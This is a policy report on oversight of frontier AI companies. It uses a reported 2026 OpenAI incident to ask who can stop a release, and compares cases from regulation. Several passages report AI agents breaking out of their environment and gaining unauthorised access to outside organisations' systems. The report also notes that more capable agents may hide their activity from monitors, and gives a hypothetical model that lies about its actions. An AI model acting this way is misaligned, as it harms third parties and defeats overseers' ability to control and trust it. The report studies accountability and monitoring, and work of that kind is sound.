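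A Chinese summary of the same report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), includes OpenAI's response. A spokesperson said the company took every safety report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns and had slowed some of its research. Employees said that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the head of information security, made most daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved.

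It is harder to establish what the directors knew. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (Reuters, 2026) cites five people who said that staff had taken security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board, some before late 2022. If so, warnings sometimes reached a forum. But those concerns were largely about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, so the directors may have learned little from them about agents breaking out.

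The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review after the break-in, according to a company statement in Fortune (2026). None of the 16 entries in OpenAI's published timeline mentions the committee or any director, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee was told anything in May or June. The technical report did not appear until 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure.

### Patterns that one company cannot see

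The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, wrote its first brief about the OpenAI incident. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. It adds that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people can control more capable ones, which may be better at hiding their activity. That would make late discovery more likely.

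*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, a limit that applies even to the best-run company.

*Who Can Say No?* recounts that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests after OpenAI disclosed an accident. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic already had the records but did not search them until OpenAI's accident prompted it to. An outside body that watched every company might have asked for the search sooner, but few outsiders could have done it as quickly, so Anthropic's staff were still the right people to carry it out.

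Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated the break-in mainly as a fault in the models and gave too little attention to failures of corporate oversight. The panel's remark about basic security practices answers part of this complaint. But Tucker and colleagues are right that an account of the agents' behaviour cannot explain why the May observations did not reach the people who restarted the tests. A forum would need to question those people as well as study the model.

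### Talking to evaluators

Outside testers have already prompted OpenAI to expand its monitoring. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI now monitors every test and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Testers also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

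The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company may reasonably punish someone for sending an evaluator secrets unrelated to the evaluation. OpenAI also let METR publish criticism two weeks after the firings. But if Korbak's account is accurate, an employee whose job included talking to METR could not be sure how to do it safely. Colleagues may now check with a lawyer before they answer an evaluator's question, and the delay could make a warning like Boisjoly's less effective.

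Companies could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in writing with each evaluator what staff may say, and by letting someone outside the company settle disputes. A forum can also defend the people who give it evidence. After Boisjoly and a fellow engineer, Allan McDonald, testified about Challenger, Thiokol took away much of their work. The Rogers Commission, which wanted their evidence, objected. Members of Congress threatened the company's contracts, and Thiokol put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint.

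### Time to build and time to check

A forum may hear everything and still not have time to make sense of it. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that companies publish two times for each new generation of model:

- **Time to build** runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release.
- **Time to check** is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review that someone defined in advance. The review would cover what the model can do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained.

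The paper uses the comparison as a sign that something may be wrong, since a review's length does not determine its quality and checking need not take less time than building. In the paper, the greater concern is "review debt", which builds up when a company trains or deploys a new model before it has dealt with important questions about the last one. Each company would therefore also publish a rule stating what it must finish before its next major step.

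If a team takes longer to review a model than the company takes to finish the next one, the team falls further behind with each model. Suppose the company finishes a model every four months and each review takes five. The first review ends five months after its model is ready, and this delay grows by a month with each model. The sixth review ends ten months after its model is ready, when two newer models are already waiting. A second team would clear the queue, but each review would still end a month after the next model was ready. To finish each review before the next model is ready, the company would need a faster review or a pause.

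Companies could manipulate both numbers. A company could start timing the build late by calling the first months of training an experiment, or finish the review early by defining it narrowly. A team could also declare a review complete without understanding the model. *Who Can Say No?* suggests that an independent supervisor measure both times, store the original logs and publish any change in how it measures them. The supervisor would time each stage of building separately, so that a late start is easier to notice. At NASA, a separate team with its own managers and budget similarly checks software that could endanger astronauts.

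Neither clock would have revealed the main problem at OpenAI, where about two months passed between a visible signal and an adequate understanding of it. The paper recommends recording that interval too. It may be the most useful of the three numbers, because a company could complete a quick review before each release and still overlook what its agents were doing between reviews.

### Trade secrets and classified information

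Companies have good reasons to keep their training methods secret from rivals, and evaluators usually accept some limits in exchange for access. Disclosing the two times would reveal much less than a technical report, though a rival could learn how fast a company can produce a new model.

Governments can see some secrets that companies would never publish, but classification can also keep information from people who need it. The Columbia board found that nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could do. Managers therefore decided that pictures of the wing were not worth having, even though they didn't know how good the pictures would be. Similarly, if the government's threshold for a dangerous model stays classified, an AI evaluator might see a worrying result in a company's tests and have no way to tell that it was the one officials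 were looking for.

Timing also limits the federal review, which Nolan reported is meant for models close to launch. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so it probably would not have been reviewed.

*Who Can Say No?* proposes a sensible compromise in which officials and companies may classify the contents of a decision record but never its existence. Anyone who withholds part of a record would have to say why and for how long. A legislator without clearance would then at least know that a warning existed and whom to ask about it.

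### Measurements that would settle the point

Companies could start by recording, for each serious incident, when an employee first saw a sign of it, when someone understood it, when the directors heard and when the first outsider heard. If the defenders are right, the gaps inside the company will be short and the delays will come mainly in reaching outsiders. If the critics are right, there will be long gaps between the first employee and the directors, as there were at NASA. Outsiders would need to check the records, because a company could make a gap look shorter by claiming that nobody had noticed the first sign.

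Incidents are too rare to show quickly whether a forum would learn enough in time, so drills would help. With the directors' agreement, an outside team could plant a realistic but false test result in a junior researcher's work and time how long it took to reach the board's safety committee, an embedded evaluator and a regulator. The team should also compare the wording at each level, since the message that reached managers of the Columbia shuttle mission left out most of the doubts originally expressed. Staff would have to know that drills take place, but not when, and the team would need to end each drill before anyone halted important work because of it.

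A third experiment would test understanding separately from communication. Researchers could mix early records from real incidents with records of harmless tests, remove the dates and names, and ask company engineers, METR's staff and government testers to mark separately the records that deserved an urgent response. The Hugging Face incident is now too famous to use, but the four cases that Anthropic found in its transcripts might work if the reviewers have not studied them. If the company's engineers did much better than the others, that would strengthen the case for keeping oversight close to them. If the outsiders did equally well, companies would find it hard to argue that nobody else could understand the evidence.

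## Will a forum use its power to stop a release?

A forum may learn of a danger in time and still let a release go ahead. Those who favour giving forums the formal power to stop a release say that a company can ignore any body without it. Sceptics reply that regulators rarely use their strongest powers, and that expert advice and bad publicity change more decisions than an unused veto.

An unused veto could mean that managers no longer propose anything reckless, or that the committee approves whatever arrives. *Who Can Say No?* calls a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". It puts more weight on how many decisions changed after someone challenged them than on the number of stops, because frequent stops could come from alert reviewers or from sloppy work earlier on.

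### Why forums ask so little

Theorists of accountability used to worry mainly about the actor. They expected public agencies to drift from what their political masters wanted and hide it, while the masters tried to catch them. In *Predicting Public Sector Accountability*, Thomas Schillemans and Madalina Busuioc (2014) turned attention to the forum. Researchers kept finding agencies that volunteered more information than the rules required, and forums that took little interest in it, which Schillemans and Busuioc called forum drift. Gijs Brandsma, for example, studied civil servants who represent their countries on EU committees, and found that many of their superiors at home seldom asked what they had agreed to.

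Incentives explain much of why legislators wait for complaints instead of scrutinizing models themselves. Spending three days on a model's safety report wins a legislator few votes, and waiting takes less time. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz defended this habit in 1984 as a sensible use of legislators' time, comparing it to relying on fire alarms instead of police patrols. But it works only if someone can notice a problem and report it, and few outsiders can observe a model that a company uses internally.

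Punishing is harder still, because a regulator that blocks a product can expect a lawsuit and angry customers, and may never be able to prove that the product was dangerous. If the regulator approved the company's earlier models, a harsh verdict on the latest one also raises questions about its past judgement.

Adding more forums won't necessarily help. *Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) describes an "accountability overload", where an organisation faces heavy demands and contradictory standards from many forums at once. A frontier company may soon report to the European Commission, several American states, an auditor and its own board, and each could reasonably assume that another will act.

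### The regulator's ladder

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of enforcement to make strong powers useful even if regulators rarely use them. The regulator begins at the wide base with persuasion. If the company won't cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, then a criminal penalty, and finally the suspension or withdrawal of the company's licence. It moves back down when the company complies.

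The regulator starts gently because many companies want to obey the law and resent officials who treat them as crooks. It saves severe penalties for companies that obey only when they must. A company has little reason to heed a warning if it knows an order will never follow. According to *Who Can Say No?*, bank supervisors use their weaker powers a thousand times for every time they use the strongest.

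Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore expect a good regulator to use its veto rarely, provided that companies believe the threat. But they also saw that if a regulator's only serious penalty is drastic, officials will find it politically impossible to impose except in extraordinary cases, and companies will realize this and stop believing the threat.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. More than four million barrels of oil then escaped from the Macondo well. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), a federal agency, had approved BP's drilling plans and could have refused them.

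MMS also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected royalties from them, sometimes in oil, which it then sold. If it stopped a well, it would receive no royalties from that well. Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, describes an agency that had to develop offshore reserves, collect the revenue and make sure that companies drilled responsibly.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in January 2011, examined one approval in detail. Four days before the explosion, BP asked MMS for permission to set a cement plug in the well about 3,300 feet below the seabed. The rules normally allowed no more than 1,000 feet, and MMS could grant an exception only if the alternative was at least as safe. An MMS official approved the request in less than 90 minutes, after BP persuaded him that another piece of equipment needed the extra depth.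 The commission could not establish what, if anything, he had done to check that the deeper plug was as safe.

On other points MMS had no rule to apply. It did not require the pressure test that the crew misread shortly before the blowout, and it had no detailed requirements for testing the cement.

The commission explains the plug decision mainly by the official's lack of training and guidance. It also blames the industry, Congress and several administrations for resisting or failing to support stronger rules and a bigger budget for the agency. Between 1985 and 2009, the number of producing wells in Gulf waters deeper than 1,000 feet rose from 65 to 602, and the number of inspectors did not keep up. Royalty revenue probably mattered more to the politicians who set the agency's budget than to the official who handled the permit.

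*Accountability and its Metaphors* (O'Kelly and Dubnick, 2014) argues that people who seem unaccountable are often answering to someone their critics have overlooked, and that harsher penalties are then a poor remedy. MMS did a fairly good job of serving politicians who wanted oil and income. A larger fine for BP would not have changed what those politicians wanted from the agency.

According to the National Commission's recommendations, the government halted deepwater drilling throughout the Gulf after the explosion, including on rigs that had nothing to do with BP's well. It also broke up MMS about a month after the spill began. The government plainly had the power to stop a rig, but it did not use that power in response to an unusual request before the explosion, which killed 11 people.

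Some proposals for AI would recreate the conflict. The Senate negotiators' draft gives an important role to the commerce secretary, whose department exists largely to promote American business. An official there who wanted to block a leading American model would have to explain the decision to colleagues whose job is to help American companies sell abroad.

### Credit Suisse

The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) asked a lot of Credit Suisse. In March 2023 clients were withdrawing money so fast that the bank was about to become insolvent, and the authorities helped its rival UBS take it over. In *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), FINMA blamed a badly executed strategy, repeated scandals and management errors. Much of the report describes FINMA's own dealings with the bank.

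| Step on the ladder | What FINMA did |
|---|---|
| Inspect | Made 108 on-site reviews from 2018 to 2022 and listed 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high-risk or critical |
| Warn | Issued nine reprimands from 2012 onwards, and later told the chair that it doubted the management could run the bank in difficult times |
| Investigate | Opened 43 preliminary investigations, filed 16 criminal charges, and completed 11 proceedings against the bank and three against individuals |
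| Restrict | Demanded extra capital, banned new ventures that would add risk in parts of the bank, and set conditions on lending to corruption-prone countries |
| Fine | Had no power to do so |
| Withdraw the licence | Never did so |

These steps had some effect. By the end of 2022 the bank had replaced 11 of its 13 top executives, and under pressure it cut that year's planned bonuses from 1.75 billion Swiss francs to 1 billion. But weaknesses it fixed in one department kept turning up in another. Over ten years it lost a total of 2.1 billion francs and awarded more than 33 billion in bonuses. FINMA thought those bonuses were too high but did not go to court over them because it expected to lose. The Swiss Times' *Finma harshly criticizes former CS management* (2023) reports that the bank's managers answered some instructions by asking for looser rules.

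FINMA said it had lacked the power to impose fines or routinely publish its enforcement cases, and that Swiss law had no regime tying each senior manager to specific responsibilities. It also asked whether its orders for extra capital should take effect during an appeal.

A supervisor has an obvious reason to blame the law when a bank it oversees has just failed. The argument about fines also looks weak, because Credit Suisse paid about 15 billion francs in fines and settlements from 2010 onwards and did not change its conduct. FINMA's own judgement was imperfect too. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) notes that FINMA had given the bank full marks for its resolution planning, the preparations for a crisis, only months before the rescue.

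FINMA's most severe sanction was the hardest to use. Withdrawing a global bank's licence would have caused the collapse that FINMA hoped to prevent, and the bank's managers could see this. A frank public warning was also dangerous because it might have started the run on deposits earlier.

The same thing could happen with AI. Once hospitals, banks and government offices depend on a model, an official who withdraws it harms all of them. Refusing a model before its release only denies customers something they don't have yet. That makes a veto before release much easier to use than a recall, but the EU's AI Act provides for recalls and has no approval step.

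### The drug regulator's advisers

The sceptics' best evidence comes from American medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve certain drugs. The committees vote, usually in public, and the agency may ignore the result. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared the votes from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's decisions. The agency acted in line with 262 of 298 votes, or 88%.

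The direction of the disagreements depends on how long one waits.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA decision matched the vote after one year | FDA decision matched the vote by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The later figures leave out eight votes that a second vote replaced. After a year, the agency had followed negative votes about as often as positive ones, but it eventually approved a third of the drugs the committees had voted against. When it approved a drug after a negative vote, approval typically took about 23 months, compared with two and a half months after a positive vote.

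An earlier study seems to contradict this, but much of the apparent strictness it found was delay. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) found that the FDA went against 22% of votes between 2008 and 2015, and was stricter than its advisers in three-quarters of those cases. The study followed each decision for only a year. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that 29 of the 48 new products the agency had held back despite a favourable vote later won approval.

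A negative vote thus often delayed approval for a long time. Companies may have used the time to collect better evidence, so a late approval doesn't always mean that the FDA overruled its advisers. But the FDA rarely called the committee back to look at the new evidence. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, suggests that the agency uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids them before a controversial reversal.

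The 88% figure may also overstate the committees' influence. Daval and colleagues note that the advisers may be predicting what the agency already plans to do, or that the agency may organise a committee to favour the answer it wants. The FDA also decides when to consult a committee, and it held 50 meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021. A committee that can't choose its own cases can therefore lose most of its influence even if the agency follows all the advice it requests.

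Public votes can still matter when the agency ignores them. In 2020 an FDA advisory committee voted almost unanimously against aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The FDA approved it the following year and three of the advisers resigned, but the vote had given doctors and insurers a public reason to doubt the drug. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then restricted its coverage largely to patients in clinical trials, and the manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024.

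This evidence doesn't show that an AI company would follow a panel's advice 88% of the time. The FDA's committees advise an agency that can keep a drug off the market and earns nothing from selling it, whereas a company's panel advises the seller. Meta's Oversight Board is the closer comparison, and it had the least influence on Meta's biggest policy change.

### What a fine is worth

A regulator without a veto has to rely largely on the threat of a penalty, such as the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual worldwide turnover. Suppose a company gains G in profit by releasing a model three months earlier, without safeguards that the law requires. If its annual worldwide turnover is T and the chance of the maximum fine is q, the expected fine is q × 0.03 × T. The early release is unprofitable on average only if the expected fine is larger than G.

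The following numbers are purely illustrative:

- annual turnover, T, is €40 billion, so the maximum fine is €1.2 billion
- the gain from the earlier release, G, is €1 billion

| Chance of the maximum fine | Expected fine | What the company still expects to gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €60 million | €940 million |
| 25% | €300 million | €700 million |
| 50% | €600 million | €400 million |
| 100% | €1.2 billion | A loss of €200 million |

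Waiting would be the better choice only if the company thought the maximum fine was at least about 83% likely. If the gain from not waiting were larger than 3% of annual turnover (12% of one quarter's turnover), even a certain fine would not be enough. The company could easily pay the fine, unlike the damages after a catastrophe, but the fine is too small to deter it.

The maximum fine is also unlikely. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of turnover. Apple's turnover was about $390 billion, so the fine was less than 2% of the maximum.

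If the Commission also kept the model out of Europe for six months, and Europe supplied 25% of the €1 billion that the model earned each quarter, the company would lose another €500 million. It would then wait if it thought the chance of both penalties was above about 59%. That is still a high chance to expect from an authority that had not opened its first formal case by early December 2026.

The arithmetic leaves out the company's reputation and its executives' consciences, and the result depends heavily on G. For a minor update worth €50 million, a 5% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to deter the company. Fines may therefore discourage carelessness over small releases but do little to deter the release of a flagship model in a close race. A veto denies the company the extra quarter, so it works even if the company doesn't expect to be punished later.

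### Releases that outsiders have stopped

Privacy regulators have interrupted or delayed AI products. In late March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks, until it added privacy notices and an age check. That June, Google postponed the launch of its chatbot Bard in the EU after Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it had not received enough information. Google launched it there the next month with some changes.

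These cases support the believers in stop authority, because two of the world's leading AI companies gave way quickly to fairly small agencies. They also suggest that a forum acts more readily when it has a settled standard to apply. An official can check whether a privacy notice exists, but there is no equally settled test for loss of control. Both interruptions were short, however, and people in other regions kept using the products. When the Italian authority acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, anyone could still download the model's weights.

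On catastrophic risk, the best-documented refusals come from inside the companies. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and a committee of its foundation twice asked for a delay. The British and American governments test models before release but have no formal power to block a release. Officials may have persuaded a company to wait, but because the federal review is secret, outsiders would find either a success or a failure hard to see.

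### A record of use

Each forum could publish an annual count of its work on frontier models. The basic entries would be:

- how many training runs, internal deployments and releases it reviewed
- how many it challenged, and how many the company changed as a result
- how many it delayed or stopped, and for how long
- how often someone overrode it, and who did so

According to *Who Can Say No?*, "we have not yet stopped anything" would be acceptable as an honest entry, and better than a description of a process.

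Supporters of stop authority should expect companies to change more decisions when the objecting body can block them than when it can only publish its objections. Researchers could test this on a single model, for instance by comparing what OpenAI changed at its committee's request with what it changed because of METR. They would have to rate how serious each change was, since a company may accept ten easy suggestions and reject the difficult one. If published criticism led to as many serious changes as objections backed by a veto, the sceptics would have the better case.

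Forums could also test themselves by having outside observers give a committee a realistic file on an invented model that breaches the company's own safety threshold. The observers would check whether the members refuse to release it and whether engineers can carry out the refusal. This would identify a committee that didn't read the file or didn't know how to use its powers. It would be a weaker test of the members' courage, because nobody loses money when they block an invented model.

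The record should therefore include the times a forum considered stopping a release and decided not to, with its reasons. Officials at MMS and FINMA made many decisions not to go further, and investigators reconstructed them only after each disaster. A regulator that had to write down why it let a worrying model through would find it harder to gradually become lenient, and its overseers could question its reasons.

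## Should named people answer, or the organisation?

A forum that is willing to use its powers must still choose whether to punish the company or the people inside it who approved the release. Punishing only the company is easier, but the cost falls on shareholders, most of whom had no part in the decision. Researchers at the University of East Anglia found that US banks tended to take more risk after enforcement actions and class-action lawsuits. This is only a correlation, and reckless banks are more likely to attract their regulators' attention, but it gives little reason to expect that penalties on companies will make them take less risk.

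### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) first analysed the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that none of them seems responsible for it. He rejected the two usual solutions, which are to blame whoever is at the top or everyone together.

The same problem can easily arise in a model release. Suppose a tester finds that a new model sometimes lies about what it has done, and reports the behaviour as rare. A manager with forty findings to summarise marks it "acceptable with monitoring". The chief executive sees no red marks on the summary and approves the release. The directors, who could object, hear that the tests are complete. If the model then does serious harm, the tester can say that others made the decision, and the directors can say that nobody told them about the lying.

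Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that we should accept far fewer of these excuses than we do. People are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion, but both exceptions are narrow. Executives cannot plead ignorance of a particular mistake if mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly. Officials who claim they had no choice usually had several options, all of them unpleasant.

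Another common excuse is that someone else would have done it anyway. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others in turn, and nobody is responsible. AI companies use a version of the excuse when they argue that a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model, and Thompson's reply seems to apply to them too.

Thompson also admits that blaming individuals is not enough after a large disaster, because individual mistakes don't account for all the harm. Part of the fault lies in how the organisation works. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) therefore proposes appointing named overseers to find and correct such faults. At OpenAI, an overseer might have been responsible for making sure that the people who restarted the tests in July 2026 knew what one team had seen its agents do in May. If the same fault caused another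 accident, a forum would know whom to question.

### A name on each decision

*Who Can Say No?* proposes a written record for every important decision, with one identifiable person as its owner. The record has five parts.

| Part | What it states | Example for a model release |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Who supplied it | The testers, and any tests they did not finish |
| Challenge | Who objected beforehand, and what they said | A researcher who thought the safeguards too weak |
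| Decision | Who decided | The chief executive |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone could still stop or undo it | Yes, if customers use the model only through the company's servers |
| Outcome | What happened afterwards | Incidents in the following months |

An independent supervisor would read the whole record. The public would see a summary that included the owner's name, whether anyone objected and what happened. Only the supervisor would see the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object safely. The record would name anyone who overrode a warning.

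The record would also cover earlier choices, such as which incidents staff classed as minor, because by the time of a release many decisions have made the release hard to refuse. AI agents would need owners too, and each agent would have a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needed, and an expiry date after which it stopped unless someone renewed it.

The best argument for a named owner is that a forum can question a person about a decision in a way it can't question a committee. An owner who expects to be questioned also has a reason to read past the summary. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in companies adopting it.

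### Scapegoats and defensive paperwork

A company could name someone with little power to refuse a release. If OpenAI's chief executive designated someone else to decide, that person might be reluctant to block a model the chief executive wanted to release. The only person prosecutors charged over the Boeing 737 MAX was a former technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

Naming a powerful person can also go wrong. Thompson describes a ritual in which a leader announces "I accept full responsibility", suffers little for it, and looks courageous. Public debate then dies down before anyone finds out what the other officials did.

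Fear of blame can make people worse at their jobs. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery, including figures for individual surgeons. A 2003 study by David Dranove and colleagues, *Is More Information Better?*, compared heart-attack patients in those states with patients elsewhere. It found that surgeons operated on healthier patients than before, and sicker patients fared worse. An executive who expected blame for every bad outcome might refuse useful releases, or commission long reports mainly as a defence.

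*Who Can Say No?* tries to avoid this by having reviewers judge the decision instead of its result. They would ask whether the owner disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left the critics alone. A careful owner whose decision turned out badly would have a good defence. This seems fair, but an ambitious owner would also know exactly what the file should look like, and a company's lawyers can produce a reassuring answer to almost any warning.

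### Senior managers in British banks

Britain has tried making named individuals answer for decisions on a large scale. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. "A buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere," it wrote in 2013. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime took effect for banks in March 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms.

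Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) watches the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) watches how firms treat customers and markets. They approve people for defined senior roles, such as chief executive, head of finance or chair of the risk committee. Each manager has a written statement of duties, and the firm draws a map showing who is responsible for what. Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, counts 21 further responsibilities that the rules prescribe, including responsibility for the firm's culture and its treatment of whistleblowers. Each should go to one person. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

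Punishments have been rare. The FCA reported 34 investigations involving senior managers by September 2020 in its *Freedom of Information* (2020) reply. After seven years, it had opened 64 investigations under the regime and completed one enforcement action, according to IFA Magazine's *Just one senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*. The law firm Linklaters puts the FCA's open investigations at about 0.02% of all senior roles held.

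That one action was against Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to identify a whistleblower. The two regulators fined him about £642,000 in 2018, which Hickman considered too little because it was only a fraction of his yearly pay. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a further fine and a ban because Staley had approved a letter that misled the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein (summarised in Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*). *FCA Eyes Higher Fines After Setbacks In Staley Case* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the FCA now plans higher fines on individuals after a series of legal setbacks that cut its sanctions against executives.

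A smaller case is closer to a model release. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready without doing enough to check. The bank had already paid £48.65 million in fines. A regulator can evidently punish both a manager and a company for the same failure, and the PRA did not have to show that Abarca caused all of it. But such cases are rare, and Latham & Watkins' *Impactful Deterrence and Doing the Right Thing* (2026) says the industry is still waiting for an instructive case on how far a manager's duty extends.

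The evidence on behaviour is more favourable. In the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), 94% of the senior managers who answered a survey said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. The PRA sensibly advises caution, since it was surveying people it regulates. A separate survey of bank employees is more persuasive because they had less reason to please the PRA. The share who agreed that their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019.

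The PRA's other figures are less impressive. Firms must tell the PRA when they discipline a manager for breaking the conduct rules, but it received only 16 such reports in about four and a half years, across roughly 7,850 senior roles. It also found no clear sign that the regime had led firms to cut bonuses more often or by larger amounts.

Hickman and Brener (2024), in *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, interviewed senior people in the industry. Some said decisions had become more careful and the records of them clearer. Others described managers who called in lawyers or avoided risks to protect themselves. The researchers found little support for the fear that good candidates would refuse the jobs. Their full study, Hickman and Brener (2025), in *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, adds that firms worked very hard on the regime at first,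 but that the regulators' attention has since moved on. *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* (2022) raises the danger that firms will treat a good culture as just complying with the rules.

The regime has probably made managers clearer about their duties. It is much harder to tell whether it has led banks to take fewer dangerous risks, because every British bank joined on the same day, leaving no comparison group. The UK government still thinks individual accountability is worth keeping, but it aims to halve the administrative burden (*Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, 2026). The necessary bill had reached the committee stage in the House of Lords by July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

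### Signing the accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every company listed in the United States to certify its accounts personally. Someone who knowingly signs a false certificate faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the offence is wilful.

The first chief executive to stand trial under this rule was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A signature shows who approved the accounts, but prosecutors must still prove what that person knew.

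The most useful study of the act's effects is probably the one Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys published in 2008. A company can inflate its reported profits through accounting choices, such as assuming that more customers will pay their bills, or through business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts that bring sales forward. They found that manipulation through accounting increased until 2002 and then fell, while manipulation through business decisions rose. Executives seem to have moved from reporting figures that a prosecutor could call false to reporting figures that were true but misleading.

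The study can't isolate the effect of the signature, because the act also changed the rules for auditors and boards, and the scandals had frightened executives. The pattern is still a warning for AI, because an executive who had to certify a model's test results could keep the certificate true by running fewer of the tests that might go badly. The certificate should therefore also state which tests the company decided not to run.

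### What happens when people expect to explain themselves

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed psychologists' laboratory experiments on accountability. They found that having to explain a judgement improves it only under fairly specific conditions.

| Situation | Typical effect |
|---|---|
| People learn, before forming an opinion, that they must explain it to an audience whose views they don't know | They think harder and look for flaws in their own reasoning |
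| They know what the audience wants to hear | They adopt its view without much thought |
| They learn that they must explain themselves only after committing to a choice | They look for reasons why they were right |
| The audience will judge how they decided | They weigh the evidence more evenly |
| The audience will judge only the result | They are more likely to persist with a failing choice |

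It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask.

In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, students chose which of two beers a company should promote and then learned that their choice had sold badly. Those who expected to be judged on their reasoning put less new money into the failing beer than those who expected to be judged on the sales. A chief executive whose previous release caused trouble faces a similar temptation to prove that releasing it was right.

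Accountability does not prevent every error. People who expect to explain themselves sometimes give weight to irrelevant facts, perhaps because ignoring information looks careless. A very long safety file could therefore make an anxious decision owner's judgement worse.

These findings suggest that the owner should write the decision record before deciding, because a record written afterwards will mostly contain justifications. The reviewers should also be people whose opinions the owner can't easily guess, which rules out a chief executive who has already announced the launch date.

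Later studies weakened the case for judging decision-makers only on their process. Bart de Langhe and colleagues found in 2011 that this improved judgement in simple tasks, where each piece of evidence counts separately, but not in complex tasks, where the meaning of one fact depends on another. Assessing whether a model is safe is a complex task in this sense.

Welton Chang and colleagues reported a larger test in 2017. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, or both. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but the reasoning group was better at sharing useful knowledge. Those who answered for both had some of the advantages of each group.

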